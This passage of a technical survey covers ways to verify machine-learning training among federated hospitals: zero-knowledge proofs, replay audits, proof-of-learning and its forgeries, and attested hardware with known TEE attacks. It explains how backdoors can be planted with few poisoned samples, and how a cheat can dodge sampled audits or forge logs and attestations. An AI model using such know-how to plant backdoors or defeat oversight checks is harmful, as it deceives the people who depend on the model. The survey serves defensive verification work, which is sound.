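If the cost grows with the number of steps, one way to reduce it is to prove something about the finished model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base their proofs on how close a model is to the best possible one. Some simple models have a single optimum $w^*$, and the error rises from it at a rate of at least $\mu$ in the sense used earlier. A small gradient then guarantees that the model is nearby:

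$$\lVert w - w^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}{\mu}$$

A proof can check one gradient over the whole dataset instead of thousands of training steps. This does not work for deep networks, because they have no single optimum. The method could still help a hospital that trains only the last layer of a pretrained network until the error stops falling.

Liang and colleagues prove something different about language models, which is how well a committed model performs on a test. An audit has five steps:

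1. The auditor chooses a score, such as the model's average error at predicting text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer fixes the calculation to be proved and commits to the model.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test examples.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the range.

The trainer must commit to the model before learning the test, because otherwise they could tune the model to pass it. The trainer keeps the parameters private, and the computation required does not depend on how long the training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report that committing to the model took 138 to 206 seconds and proving took another 41 to 59 seconds. Proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters.

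The team produced these figures by timing the main operations separately, using made-up numbers in matrices of the right size, and adding up the times, rather than by timing complete proofs about trained models. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. They had the graphics processor to themselves, and the same work ran up to 70 times slower when other people were using it.

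The proof does not show which data the trainer used or how it trained. E could skip the agreed training and still pass if its model scored well. A model with a backdoor could also pass, unless the auditor's tests happened to include the trigger. The five hospitals have little need for such a proof of their shared model, because they all receive a copy and can test it themselves. The proof would be more useful to a regulator or a customer that is not allowed to have the model.

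### Showing whose records went into the training

A proof of training does not show whether the committed data belongs to someone else. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove its case in the usual way, the bank would have to reveal those records, which European data-protection law may forbid.

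In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to its records before training and the company commits to its training data. The company later proves that it carried out each step of gradient descent correctly. An auditor also checks a proof for each training record showing whether it is in the bank's set. The auditor learns which records overlap without seeing what they contain.

Hospital A could use the same method if it suspected E of padding its archive with copies of A's X-rays. The membership check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, or about 100 megabytes and 23 seconds for E's 5,000 images. But the check only detects commitments to exactly the same data, so if E changed one pixel in each copy, the images would count as new.

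The proof of training itself covers only linear and logistic regression. Sharma tested it on credit-card records with up to 23 features and batch sizes of up to 256. The protocol identified every overlapping record and produced no false positives at every mixture of the two datasets. In those tests the company made its commitments honestly, as the protocol requires.

The company commits to each column of its table for the training proof and to each row for the membership check, but the protocol does not prove that the two sets of commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records and commit to them by column, but commit to harmless records by row. Sharma describes closing this gap as the most important task for future work. The hospitals would face the same problem if they registered their archives with a Merkle tree and used polynomial commitments for the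 proof.

Sharma also found and fixed an error in the linear regression verifier, which did not check that the prediction errors used in training matched the committed labels. A hospital could therefore have committed to a radiologist's true labels, trained on false ones and still produced a proof that the verifier accepted. A proof guarantees only what its constraints check, so someone independent should review the constraints before the hospitals rely on the proof.

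The table compares what these systems prove. The times come from different machines and are mostly the developers' own measurements. Liang and colleagues re-ran Garg and colleagues' system but used published figures for Kaizen because its code was not public.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | Under 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation | About 30 seconds | 350 MB | The declared training on committed data produced the committed model |
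| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | Fully connected network, 10 million | 0.86 seconds per step | 0.19 seconds per step | About 9 kB per step, including commitments | Every calculation in a block of 1,024 steps is correct |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | VGG-11, 10 million | 882 seconds per step | 0.13 seconds for the run | 1.63 MB for the run | All steps so far, on committed data, led to the committed model |
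| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapters of rank 8 or 16; no model size given | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the run | 4 to 6 MB for the run | A public model and committed data led to the released adapter |
| Liang and colleagues (partial benchmarks) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds per test | Under 0.5 seconds | 17 to 20 MB | A committed model reaches a stated score |
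| Sharma | Linear and logistic regression, up to 23 features | About 3 seconds per step | About 0.5 seconds per step | About 80 kB per step, plus 20 kB per record | Each step is correct, and which records overlap with another owner's |

### Proofs that allow for rounding

All the systems in the table prove an exact calculation on numbers rounded to a fixed-point format. Hospitals that train with ordinary floating-point software would therefore have to switch to a fixed-point version, or the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one they trained.

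In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study proofs in which the prover and the verifier both round their numbers. The prover claims that $y$ is close to the exact result $C(x)$ of a calculation. The hospitals would choose the largest error they would accept, $\Delta$, and the method supplies a smaller threshold, $\Delta_0$. The verifier always accepts an honest prover if $|y - C(x)| \le \Delta_0$ and rejects with high probability if $|y - C(x)| > \Delta$. Between the two thresholds, the verifier may accept or reject.

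Ordinary sumcheck does not work if the verifier simply tolerates small differences. It relies on a false polynomial almost never matching the true one exactly at a random point. But the false polynomial may come close, and a dishonest prover could reduce its error a little in every round until the error falls within the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues solved this problem for a single sumcheck earlier in 2026.

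Das and colleagues extend the solution to calculations with many layers. They choose all the random points from the unit circle in the complex plane, where they can control how errors grow. They set the tolerances in reverse order, starting with the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output stays large enough to detect at every later check.

Their results are theorems, not timings of a working system. The numerical precision they prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the calculation. A complete training run, written as one calculation, has thousands of forward and backward passes, so it would need very precise numbers. The hospitals could prove each step separately, but a dishonest hospital could then use the error permitted in every step to push the model gradually in the direction it wants.

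## Re-running random samples of the training

With a system like Kaizen, proving one round of hospital A's training could take about four months. A replay audit takes much less time because the auditor re-runs only randomly chosen parts of the training and compares the results with those the hospital recorded. In the simplest version, the auditor needs to see the images used in those parts.

### How an audit works

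In the earlier example, hospital A trains for 12,500 steps in each round. It could divide them into 250 segments of 50 steps, and the audit would run as follows.

1. At the start of each segment, A saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters, the optimizer's internal state and the state of any random-number generator. A also records which images go into each batch.
2. At the end of the round, A saves a final checkpoint, builds a Merkle tree over all these records and publishes the root.
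3. Only then does a random challenge select the segments.
4. For each selected segment, A opens the checkpoints at the start and end, along with the 800 images it used in between. The auditor checks the checkpoints against the new root and the images against the root of A's registered archive.
5. The auditor loads the first checkpoint, re-runs the 50 steps and compares the result with the second.

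A model with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes, so the 251 checkpoints need about 10 gigabytes. An optimizer such as Adam stores two extra numbers for each parameter, which triples the total.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a system that lets one scientist check another's training run. If a segment starts at parameters $w$, the trainer's recorded result is $w'$ and the auditor's result is $\hat w$, they measure the error as

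$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w \rVert}$$

The error is 0 if the two results match exactly, and 1 if the trainer did no work and recorded the starting parameters as the result.

The checkpoints must also form an unbroken sequence. The first must match the shared model that the aggregator sent, each segment must start where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint must match the update that A submits. SciCheck does not yet check this, so a dishonest scientist could record segments from an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues say that comparing the hashes of neighbouring checkpoints would prevent this. OVIG, the system for checking outsourced training, avoids the problem by using a single checkpoint as the end of one segment and the start of the next.

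### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a hospital tampered with a share $s$ of its segments. One random draw misses them all with probability $1-s$, and $k$ draws miss them with probability $(1-s)^k$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

An auditor who never draws the same segment twice does slightly better than this.

Large-scale cheating is easy to catch. If hospital B makes one pass over its data instead of five and invents the remaining checkpoints, 80 per cent of its segments are false, and an auditor who samples two segments will catch it 96 per cent of the time. If a hospital tampers with only 1 per cent of its segments, the auditor needs 299 samples for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The same number is enough whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million.

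However, if a hospital alters only one segment in a run of 10,000, an auditor who re-runs 299 random segments has about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor would have to re-run 9,500 segments.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small networks by fabricating part of a run and drawing ten segments. When they fabricated a tenth of the run, the formula gave a maximum pass rate of 35 per cent for dishonest runs. The measured rates were 31 to 49 per cent, depending on the type of network. When they fabricated half, none passed.

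A saboteur can lower the chance of detection by concentrating the poison in a few segments. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. Suppose hospital E registers a clean archive but slips 250 poisoned X-rays into its training. At 16 images per batch, they fill 16 batches, which fit into one segment. E's round has only about 31 segments, so an auditor who re-runs ten at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding the altered one, and could reasonably re-run them all. In a run with 10,000 segments, the auditor would probably miss it.

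A backdoor planted in such a short burst of poisoning might not last, because later training on clean data can weaken it. If E had to repeat the attack in 100 rounds, with a 3 per cent chance of detection in each, the chance of being caught at least once would be about 95 per cent. But a partner that alters its parameters directly needs to falsify only one step. The auditor can make this harder by always re-running the last segment and any segment in which the parameters moved unusually far.

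The formula also assumes that the partner cannot see the draws until it has committed to the whole run. In SciCheck, the trainer commits after each pass over the data, learns which segments of that pass the auditor has drawn, and deletes the rest. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer knows when it has seen the last one and can fabricate everything after it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently, so that earlier draws give no information about later ones.

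No number of samples will expose poisoned images that E added to its archive before it registered the archive, because the auditor re-runs the training on the same images and gets the same result.

### Why honest runs differ

Two honest computers often get slightly different results from the same training step because they round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Each training step builds on the previous one, so small differences can grow.

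The hospitals could require exact replay, in which the auditor uses the same kind of chip as the original training run, and software that always adds numbers in the same order. Any difference then counts as a fault, so the auditor only needs to compare hashes. But all five hospitals would need compatible equipment, and the software might run more slowly.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another option in 2024, in which the trainer records its rounding. Suppose the trainer gets 100.501 and rounds to 101, while the auditor gets 100.499 and would round to 100. With the trainer's record, the auditor knows to use 101 as well. Su and colleagues calculate that this method needs 4.75 times as much extra computation as OVIG and about 1,150 times as much storage. Their test task favours OVIG, because the trainer adjusts only a small part of the model but, under the rounding method, has to record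 rounding throughout the model.

Most recent systems instead accept any result within a tolerance band, set by measuring how much honest runs differ. Honest partners fail the audit if the band is too narrow, and dishonest partners can pass if it is too wide. SciCheck sets its limit on the error $e$ at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. For image classifiers, this gave limits between 0.05 and 0.84. In one fabricated run, the auditor drew a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65.

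### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed a form of replay audit that later systems build on. It was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it, and to let someone who spread training over many untrusted computers check the work.

The trainer keeps a log. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), it contains checkpoints, the data used at each step and the settings needed to repeat the updates. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log, which every recorded step has to meet:

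$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\; g(\theta_i, x_i)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a checkpoint, $x_i$ the batch, $g$ the training step, $d$ a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log takes at least as much work as training, because a thief has the final model but not the random starting point or the path from it. Their analysis showed that working backwards through gradient descent takes at least as much computation as going forwards, but a forger can produce a log without working backwards.

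The thief can meet this condition without doing any training. The thief draws a straight line from random starting parameters to the stolen model and places checkpoints along it, each less than $\varepsilon/2$ from the next. The thief then declares a step size so small that one training step moves the parameters by less than $\varepsilon/2$. Every re-run step ends within $\varepsilon$ of the next checkpoint, so the log passes.

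An attack paper published in August 2021, five months after the original proposal, likened forged logs to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. The research group that had proposed the method followed with *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* in 2022. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the later research as showing that a forger can produce a passing log with less work than honest training takes.

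The straight-line forgery would not work on the hospitals, because they agree on the starting model, the step size and the number of steps in advance. Registered archives also prevent E from inventing data to fit a false path. These rules make forgery harder, but nobody has proved that they make it impossible. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to pass the check.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different check on training data in 2023. A language model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than others, so an auditor can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data the trainer declared. Liu and Sharma point out that the declared data will produce the effect even if the trainer also used undeclared data. In their tests, the method did not reliably detect added data. Su and colleagues tested a version of the method against an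 attack that changes a model's answers to chosen inputs. The attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time, the same rate as with no check.

### Auditors who can see the data

The systems published in 2026 differ mainly in who re-runs the sampled steps, which determines who sees the data.

| System | Who re-runs the steps | Who else sees the data | Largest model tested | Whom or what the others must trust |
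|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues (SciCheck) | A second scientist | That scientist | 500,000 parameters | The second scientist |
| Su and colleagues (OVIG) | A committee | The committee | 4 billion parameters, with up to about 1 billion trained | A majority of the committee |
| Su and colleagues (OPFL) | A committee, inside MPC | Nobody | 600 million parameters, with small adapters trained | A majority of the committee, whose members also follow the MPC protocol |
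| Liu and Sharma (Training Witnesses) | A program on the trainer's computer | Nobody | 2 billion parameters | The program |

SciCheck's verifier first trains a reference model and compares statistics about that model's gradients with those from the submitted run, then re-runs segments of the training. The comparison exposed strong tampering that affected every step, but could hardly distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones. Re-running ten segments without this comparison was at least as accurate as using both checks.

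The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Re-running the segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two of the three types of network, but it rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for the image classifier, which is the closest of the three to an X-ray model.

OVIG is designed for a customer who pays another company to adapt a model. Each committee member re-runs the selected segments and calculates two gradients on the same batch, one at its own end result and one at the company's. The member ranks the differences between the gradients by size and compares them with limits at about 20 percentiles, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few parameters. Su and colleagues set the limits by measuring honest runs on ten kinds of GPU and tripling the results.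 Even without that margin, fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest steps failed. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, up to 1.1 per cent of honest segments failed even with the margin.

The system caught every attempt to skip part of a batch, reuse an old gradient, lower the numerical precision or alter the inputs. Another test used an attacker that knew the system's limits and added as much of a harmful gradient as would pass. On the 4-billion-parameter model, OVIG reduced this attack's success rate from 86 per cent to zero. A proof-of-learning check based on overall distance also stopped the attack when checkpoints were one step apart, but the attack always succeeded when they were 2,000 steps apart.

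Ordinary accuracy tests cannot replace these audits. An unchecked attack on an image classifier changed all ten predictions it targeted but lowered overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent. The hospitals' test on set-aside X-rays would probably miss a drop this small.

For a training run of a million steps, Su and colleagues estimate that auditing 5 per cent of the segments adds 14.3 per cent to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. The run then has 500 segments and the committee re-runs 25 of them, so a company that tampers with one segment has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection. OVIG relies on financial penalties to make tampering unprofitable on average.

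Su and colleagues base the limits entirely on experiments, and they warn that the limits may not hold after a large change in the model, training method or hardware. They also exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's internal state. The committee has to see the training data, which is a bigger problem for the hospitals.

### Re-running steps on hidden images

OPFL avoids this problem by re-running the sampled steps inside MPC, so the committee's computers calculate the gradient without seeing the images. They compare it with the gradient the hospital committed to and reveal only whether the update passed. MPC software represents numbers differently from a GPU, so OPFL also needs tolerance limits. In one test, 32 per cent of honest steps failed when the limits were based on 20 honest steps, and none failed when they were based on 100.

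Su and colleagues tested OPFL on three models, attacking a fifth of 2,000 training steps. In these attacks, they reused old gradients, reversed or enlarged gradients, or trained on false labels. OPFL rejected every attacked step and accepted every honest one. The team audited every step, so the results show how well the comparison works but not how often a random sample would find an attack.

In the label test, the gradients differed because the attacker trained on false labels and the committee re-ran the step with the true ones. The test does not show that OPFL detects poisoned data, and labels that hospital E falsified before registration would pass. Su and colleagues explicitly exclude such poisoned local data and leave it to other defences, such as filters on suspicious updates.

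One cost estimate assumes five participants that each take 1,000 training steps, with one image per step and a network of about 62,000 parameters. Checking all 5,000 steps in multi-party computation (MPC) would take 32 minutes, and checking 1 per cent would take 19 seconds. Extrapolation from published figures suggests that a zero-knowledge system would take more than three hours. These times exclude communication, commitments and calibration.

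At the same rate, checking all of hospital A's 200,000 image calculations in one round would take about 21 hours, and checking 1 per cent would take 13 minutes. An X-ray network could easily have a hundred times as many parameters, so the real times would be much longer. If the committee audits 1 per cent of the steps, it has a 63 per cent chance of catching a participant that skips 100 of its 1,000 steps. Auditing 5 per cent raises that chance to 99.4 per cent.

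In Su and colleagues' method, each participant takes only one training step per round. They say it extends to several steps if the participant commits to every intermediate state, which for hospital A would mean 12,500 states per round. Privacy depends on the committee members keeping what they receive to themselves, because if too many shared it, they could reconstruct the selected images. In the tests, three computers ran the MPC protocol, and Su and colleagues assumed that all of them would follow it.

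### Re-running steps on the partner's own computer

In Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, the data never leaves the trainer's computer. A checking program runs alongside the training software and adds a signed record after every step. In their tests, it re-ran each step with a probability of 1 per cent. Re-runs use the same compiled code and hardware as the original step, which largely avoids the rounding problem. Everyone else checks the resulting certificate without repeating any training.

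The program records the model's parameters as a "sketch", using the compressed hashes described earlier. If the compression reduces each row of a matrix to 20 numbers, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least 21 parameters in that row. When the program re-runs a step, it compares the sketch, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen parameter. If a change alters only 21 of a model's 2 billion parameters, the chance of choosing one of them is about one in 100 million. The proof therefore gives almost no protection against a small change designed to leave the sketch the same.

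The experimental results are more encouraging. An attack optimised against the sketch of a model with 100 million parameters could not change the model's behaviour on chosen text much without also disturbing its behaviour on ordinary text.

The program also records a hash of every short run of consecutive word fragments in the training text, so that a verifier can check whether a particular document was used. The verifier calculates the same hashes for the document and looks for matches. A match shows that the trainer used the passage. If there is no match and the certificate is sound, the trainer left that exact passage out but might have used a reworded version. This could be a privacy risk with medical records, because anyone with a copy of a patient's record could find out whether a hospital had trained on it.

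Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased the largest model's training time by up to 19 per cent and its memory use by up to 11 per cent. They report that it is almost certain to detect data substitution at any level that earlier research found effective for poisoning. However, their simulated attacks spread the altered data evenly over the run. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 steps, re-running 1 per cent of the steps has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the attacker packs them into ten steps, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

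The certificate is only as trustworthy as the checking program, which runs on a computer that the suspected cheat controls. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographic guarantee that the program ran correctly. The fast version relies instead on disguised (obfuscated) code. Someone who broke the obfuscation could sign a certificate for training that never happened.

The researchers gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a certificate, and the agent failed. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and a hospital with a strong motive could spend months trying. The other hospitals would have better reason to trust the program if it ran inside a processor designed to keep out the computer's owner.

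## Training inside attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or change it. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the owner's software never holds, and it can sign a statement of what code is running, called an attestation. Hospital E could then train on its own computer, and the other hospitals could check the attestation's signature instead of repeating the training.

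### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the other hospitals want to confirm that E is running the agreed training program.

1. All the hospitals inspect the program's source code, build it and hash the result. This hash is the measurement they expect.
2. E starts the program in the TEE, and the hardware hashes the code as it loads.
3. The other hospitals send a fresh random number, so that E cannot reuse an old attestation. The program creates a new pair of keys and passes the random number and its public key to the hardware.
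4. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the public key with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
5. The other hospitals check the signature through certificates that lead back to the manufacturer, and compare the measurement with the one they expect.
6. If everything matches, they accept updates signed with the program's new key. If they are sending it images, they encrypt them so that only this program can read them.

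A GPU needs its own attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a set-up in which the remote party checks reports from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both reports pass.

### Putting the dataset in the signed statement

These steps verify the code but not the images. Hospital E could register a clean archive, start the agreed program and have it train on a poisoned copy. The measurement would match and the signature would be genuine, but the update would contain the backdoor. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, explain that attestations made when a program starts usually don't cover the data, which may not be available yet.

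The hardware can also sign a short value that the program supplies while it runs, and the hospitals can use this to include the dataset's root. After training, the program asks for

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(M,\; H(q \,\|\, r_D \,\|\, H(w) \,\|\, H(w'))\big)$$

$k$ is the chip's secret key, $M$ the measurement of the code, $q$ the random number, $r_D$ the root of the dataset, $w$ the shared model that E received, and $w'$ the model that E sent back. The other hospitals compare $r_D$ with the root E registered, $w$ with the model the aggregator sent out, and $w'$ with the update that arrived.

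The hardware will sign whatever value the program gives it, so E must not be able to type in the root. The agreed program therefore has to check each image against the Merkle tree when reading it, and stop if one fails. Like a proof of training, the signed statement then supports the claims that the data is unaltered and the update was computed correctly.

### One shared machine or five local ones

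The hospitals could send all 100,000 images to one attested machine, or each could train in an attested machine of its own.

| | One shared machine | A machine at each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Where the images go | To the shared machine, encrypted | Nowhere |
| What the hardware must do | Keep the images secret and run the agreed code | Run the agreed code |
| Who could tamper with the hardware | Whoever runs the shared machine | The hospital that the others are checking |
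| Accuracy | The same as ordinary central training | The same as ordinary federated learning |
| Communication | Every image once | The model in both directions, every round |

In both designs the hospitals have to trust the chip manufacturer and their own reading of the code. Neither design changes the model's accuracy, because the processor does the same floating-point calculations as usual. Any difference in accuracy comes from the choice between central and federated training.

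The shared machine may also need less communication. If each image is 1 megabyte, the hospitals upload 100 gigabytes once. Sending a 40-megabyte model to five hospitals and back uses 400 megabytes a round, so it reaches the same total after 250 rounds.

The larger difference is what happens if the protection fails. The shared machine could leak patient data from every hospital. A leak from E's machine exposes images that E already has, but it may also give E the program's secret key, which E could use to sign a false update.

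The hospitals could also run only the aggregator in a TEE. This would hide individual updates from the contractor and show that it averaged them correctly, but would not show how each hospital produced its update.

### What confidential computing on GPUs costs

Early measurements of training on several protected GPUs were discouraging. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the usual arrangement, in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, the GPUs have to combine their gradients over connections that lie outside the protected chips, so each GPU has to encrypt what it sends, and decrypt and check what it receives.

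The GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. Lee and colleagues count $4(n-1)$ encryption and authentication operations for each exchange among $n$ GPUs, or 12 operations for four GPUs. With four GPUs, each training step takes five exchanges (60 operations) for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and 142 exchanges (1,704 operations) for the language model GPT-2 XL.

On four GPUs, training steps took on average 8.68 times as long with protection as without it. ResNet-50 took 3.29 times as long and GPT-2 XL took 41.6 times as long, though sending data in fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about three times. Nvidia had not released its software for protecting several GPUs together, so the team wrote encryption code to imitate it. On a single GPU, where the team could compare this code with Nvidia's software, the times differed by up to 16 per cent.

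Asad and Grunseid measured the real system on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs and found a much smaller slowdown. A training step for a language model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, an increase of 13 per cent. The increase was 11 per cent for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each word fragment. It was 24 per cent when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, which makes the calculations themselves faster. The slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

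The two studies split the work between GPUs differently, so the difference between their results does not show how much the hardware improved. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of computing, and they measured speed but did not test security. They also did not measure training across several machines, where protection blocks the fastest route between GPUs on different machines.

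An X-ray model with 10 million parameters fits easily on one GPU, so training it avoids most of this traffic. In Guo and colleagues' tests, using protected virtual machines with one GPU each reduced GPT-2's training speed by about 4 per cent. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier add far more overhead.

### VerifiableFL: integrity without secrets

Guo and colleagues designed ExclaveFL, called VerifiableFL in an earlier version, for federated learning in which any participant may be dishonest. They object to ordinary TEEs because attestation often depends on a secret key in the memory of the suspect's computer. In the steps above, that is the key the program creates for signing updates. If E extracts it, E can sign any update and the others will believe it came from the attested program.

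Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, which are clues such as the pattern of memory accesses. Manufacturers do not promise to stop all of these leaks. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to one such study, classes the techniques as known behaviour outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent, and advises developers to write software that leaks less.

Guo and colleagues instead propose an "exclave", a protected environment that prevents tampering but does not hide the data inside it from its operator. E can read everything inside its own exclave, which is harmless because the images already belong to E. The only secret is the key used to sign attestations, which a separate security processor on the chip holds and never passes to software.

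Each exclave performs one task and produces a signed record with the measurement of its code and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. With short made-up hashes, part of one round might look like this:

| Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| E trains | Shared model a1, dataset root r5 | Local model c5 |
| E adds privacy noise | c5 | d5 |
| The aggregator averages | d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 | Average f1 |
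| The aggregator updates the model | f1, a1 | Shared model a2 |

The next round starts from a2. An auditor checks every signature with the chip manufacturer and then links two records whenever an output of one is an input of the other. In Guo and colleagues' notation, the links are

$$E = \{(v_y, v_x) : v_y.\mathrm{in} \cap v_x.\mathrm{out} \neq \emptyset\}$$

where $v_x$ is the earlier record and $v_y$ the later one. The result is a graph that leads from the finished model back to the registered datasets.

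The auditor can use the graph to check several claims:

- *Everyone ran the agreed code.* Each measurement must be on the approved list.
- *Nobody changed a model in transit.* If E sends d9 instead of d5, the aggregator's record lists an input that no task produced, and the link is missing.
- *The aggregator included everyone.* If it drops hospital D, its record has only four inputs.
- *Nobody skipped the privacy noise.* If E does, c5 goes straight into the average.
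- *The datasets stayed the same.* If E changes its archive between rounds, r5 changes too.
- *Each hospital cleaned its data as agreed.* The cleaning program's output must have the same root as the dataset used for training.

The auditor sees only hashes, not the X-rays. The service that stores the records does not need to be trustworthy, because it cannot forge a signature and withholding a record would leave a gap. Guo and colleagues point out that these checks work however many participants are dishonest, whereas many defences that compare updates need an honest majority.

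The team built the system on NVFlare, Nvidia's open-source software for federated learning, and ran it on Microsoft's cloud with four participants. The table shows how much each kind of protection reduced training speed compared with no protection.

| Model | Task | Ordinary protected virtual machines | ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | Language | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | Language | About 4% | Just under 10% |
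| MobileBERT | Finding disease names in text | 4% | 5% |
| BERT | Finding disease names in text | 4% | 8% |
| VGG9 | Images | 4% | 9% |
| LeNet | Images | 7% | 11% |

For GPT-2, ten rounds took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. More than half of the extra time was spent coordinating the exclaves and moving the model between them, since each runs in its own virtual machine. Signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds, but hashing a gigabyte of data takes almost 0.7 seconds. Checking the dataset against its Merkle tree also slows reading from disk, and cut read speed by 62 per cent in a test that only read data. This may affect a hospital with a large image archive more than these tests suggest, because the test images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

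Auditing takes little time or storage. In a test with artificial records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 megabytes of storage.

These tests measured speed, and the case that the system catches cheating rests on its design. That case depends on several assumptions.

The prototype is less secure than the proposed design. True exclaves need a change to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make, so the team used a software substitute for the security processor. The substitute runs on the main processor and shares components such as caches with programs that the attacker controls, so its signing key could leak. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody carries out an advanced physical attack, such as extracting keys from the security processor.

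A record shows only that the agreed code produced the stated output from the stated inputs at least once. If the code makes random choices, E could run it many times and submit the result it likes best. The hospitals can prevent this by fixing the source of randomness in advance, as they would for the order of the batches.

Exclaves also let the contractor who runs the aggregator read every update. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation if the updates need to stay private. They do not address data that a participant poisoned before training, though their system can show that an agreed filter ran on that data.

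### When the suspect owns the machine

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker must control the operating system and place a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The device records encrypted memory traffic, from which the attacker can work out secret keys. Two other attacks published shortly before, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on an older type of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail was the first to work on the current type, DDR5, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

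The stolen keys can include the one that signs attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can then also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE. This would be worse for the hospitals than a data leak, because E could use the signing key to produce a validly signed statement that the agreed code turned the registered archive into whatever update E chose. Including the dataset's root in the statement would not help, because E could copy in the correct root.

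Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation.

That position is easier to defend for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked racks keep most attackers away from the hardware. It leaves a serious gap when each hospital trains on its own machine. E owns the building, employs the administrators and can open the server whenever it likes.

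Exclaves remove part of the problem, since reading their memory reveals no useful key if the security processor works as intended. But they still depend on the hardware to prevent tampering, and researchers have found weaknesses there too:

- AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that an attacker with physical access and control of the system could compromise integrity as well as confidentiality. AMD plans no mitigation.
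- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns the security processor, which exclaves rely on for signatures. An attacker with physical access could potentially run their own code on it. AMD considers this out of scope too, but released mitigations from December 2025.
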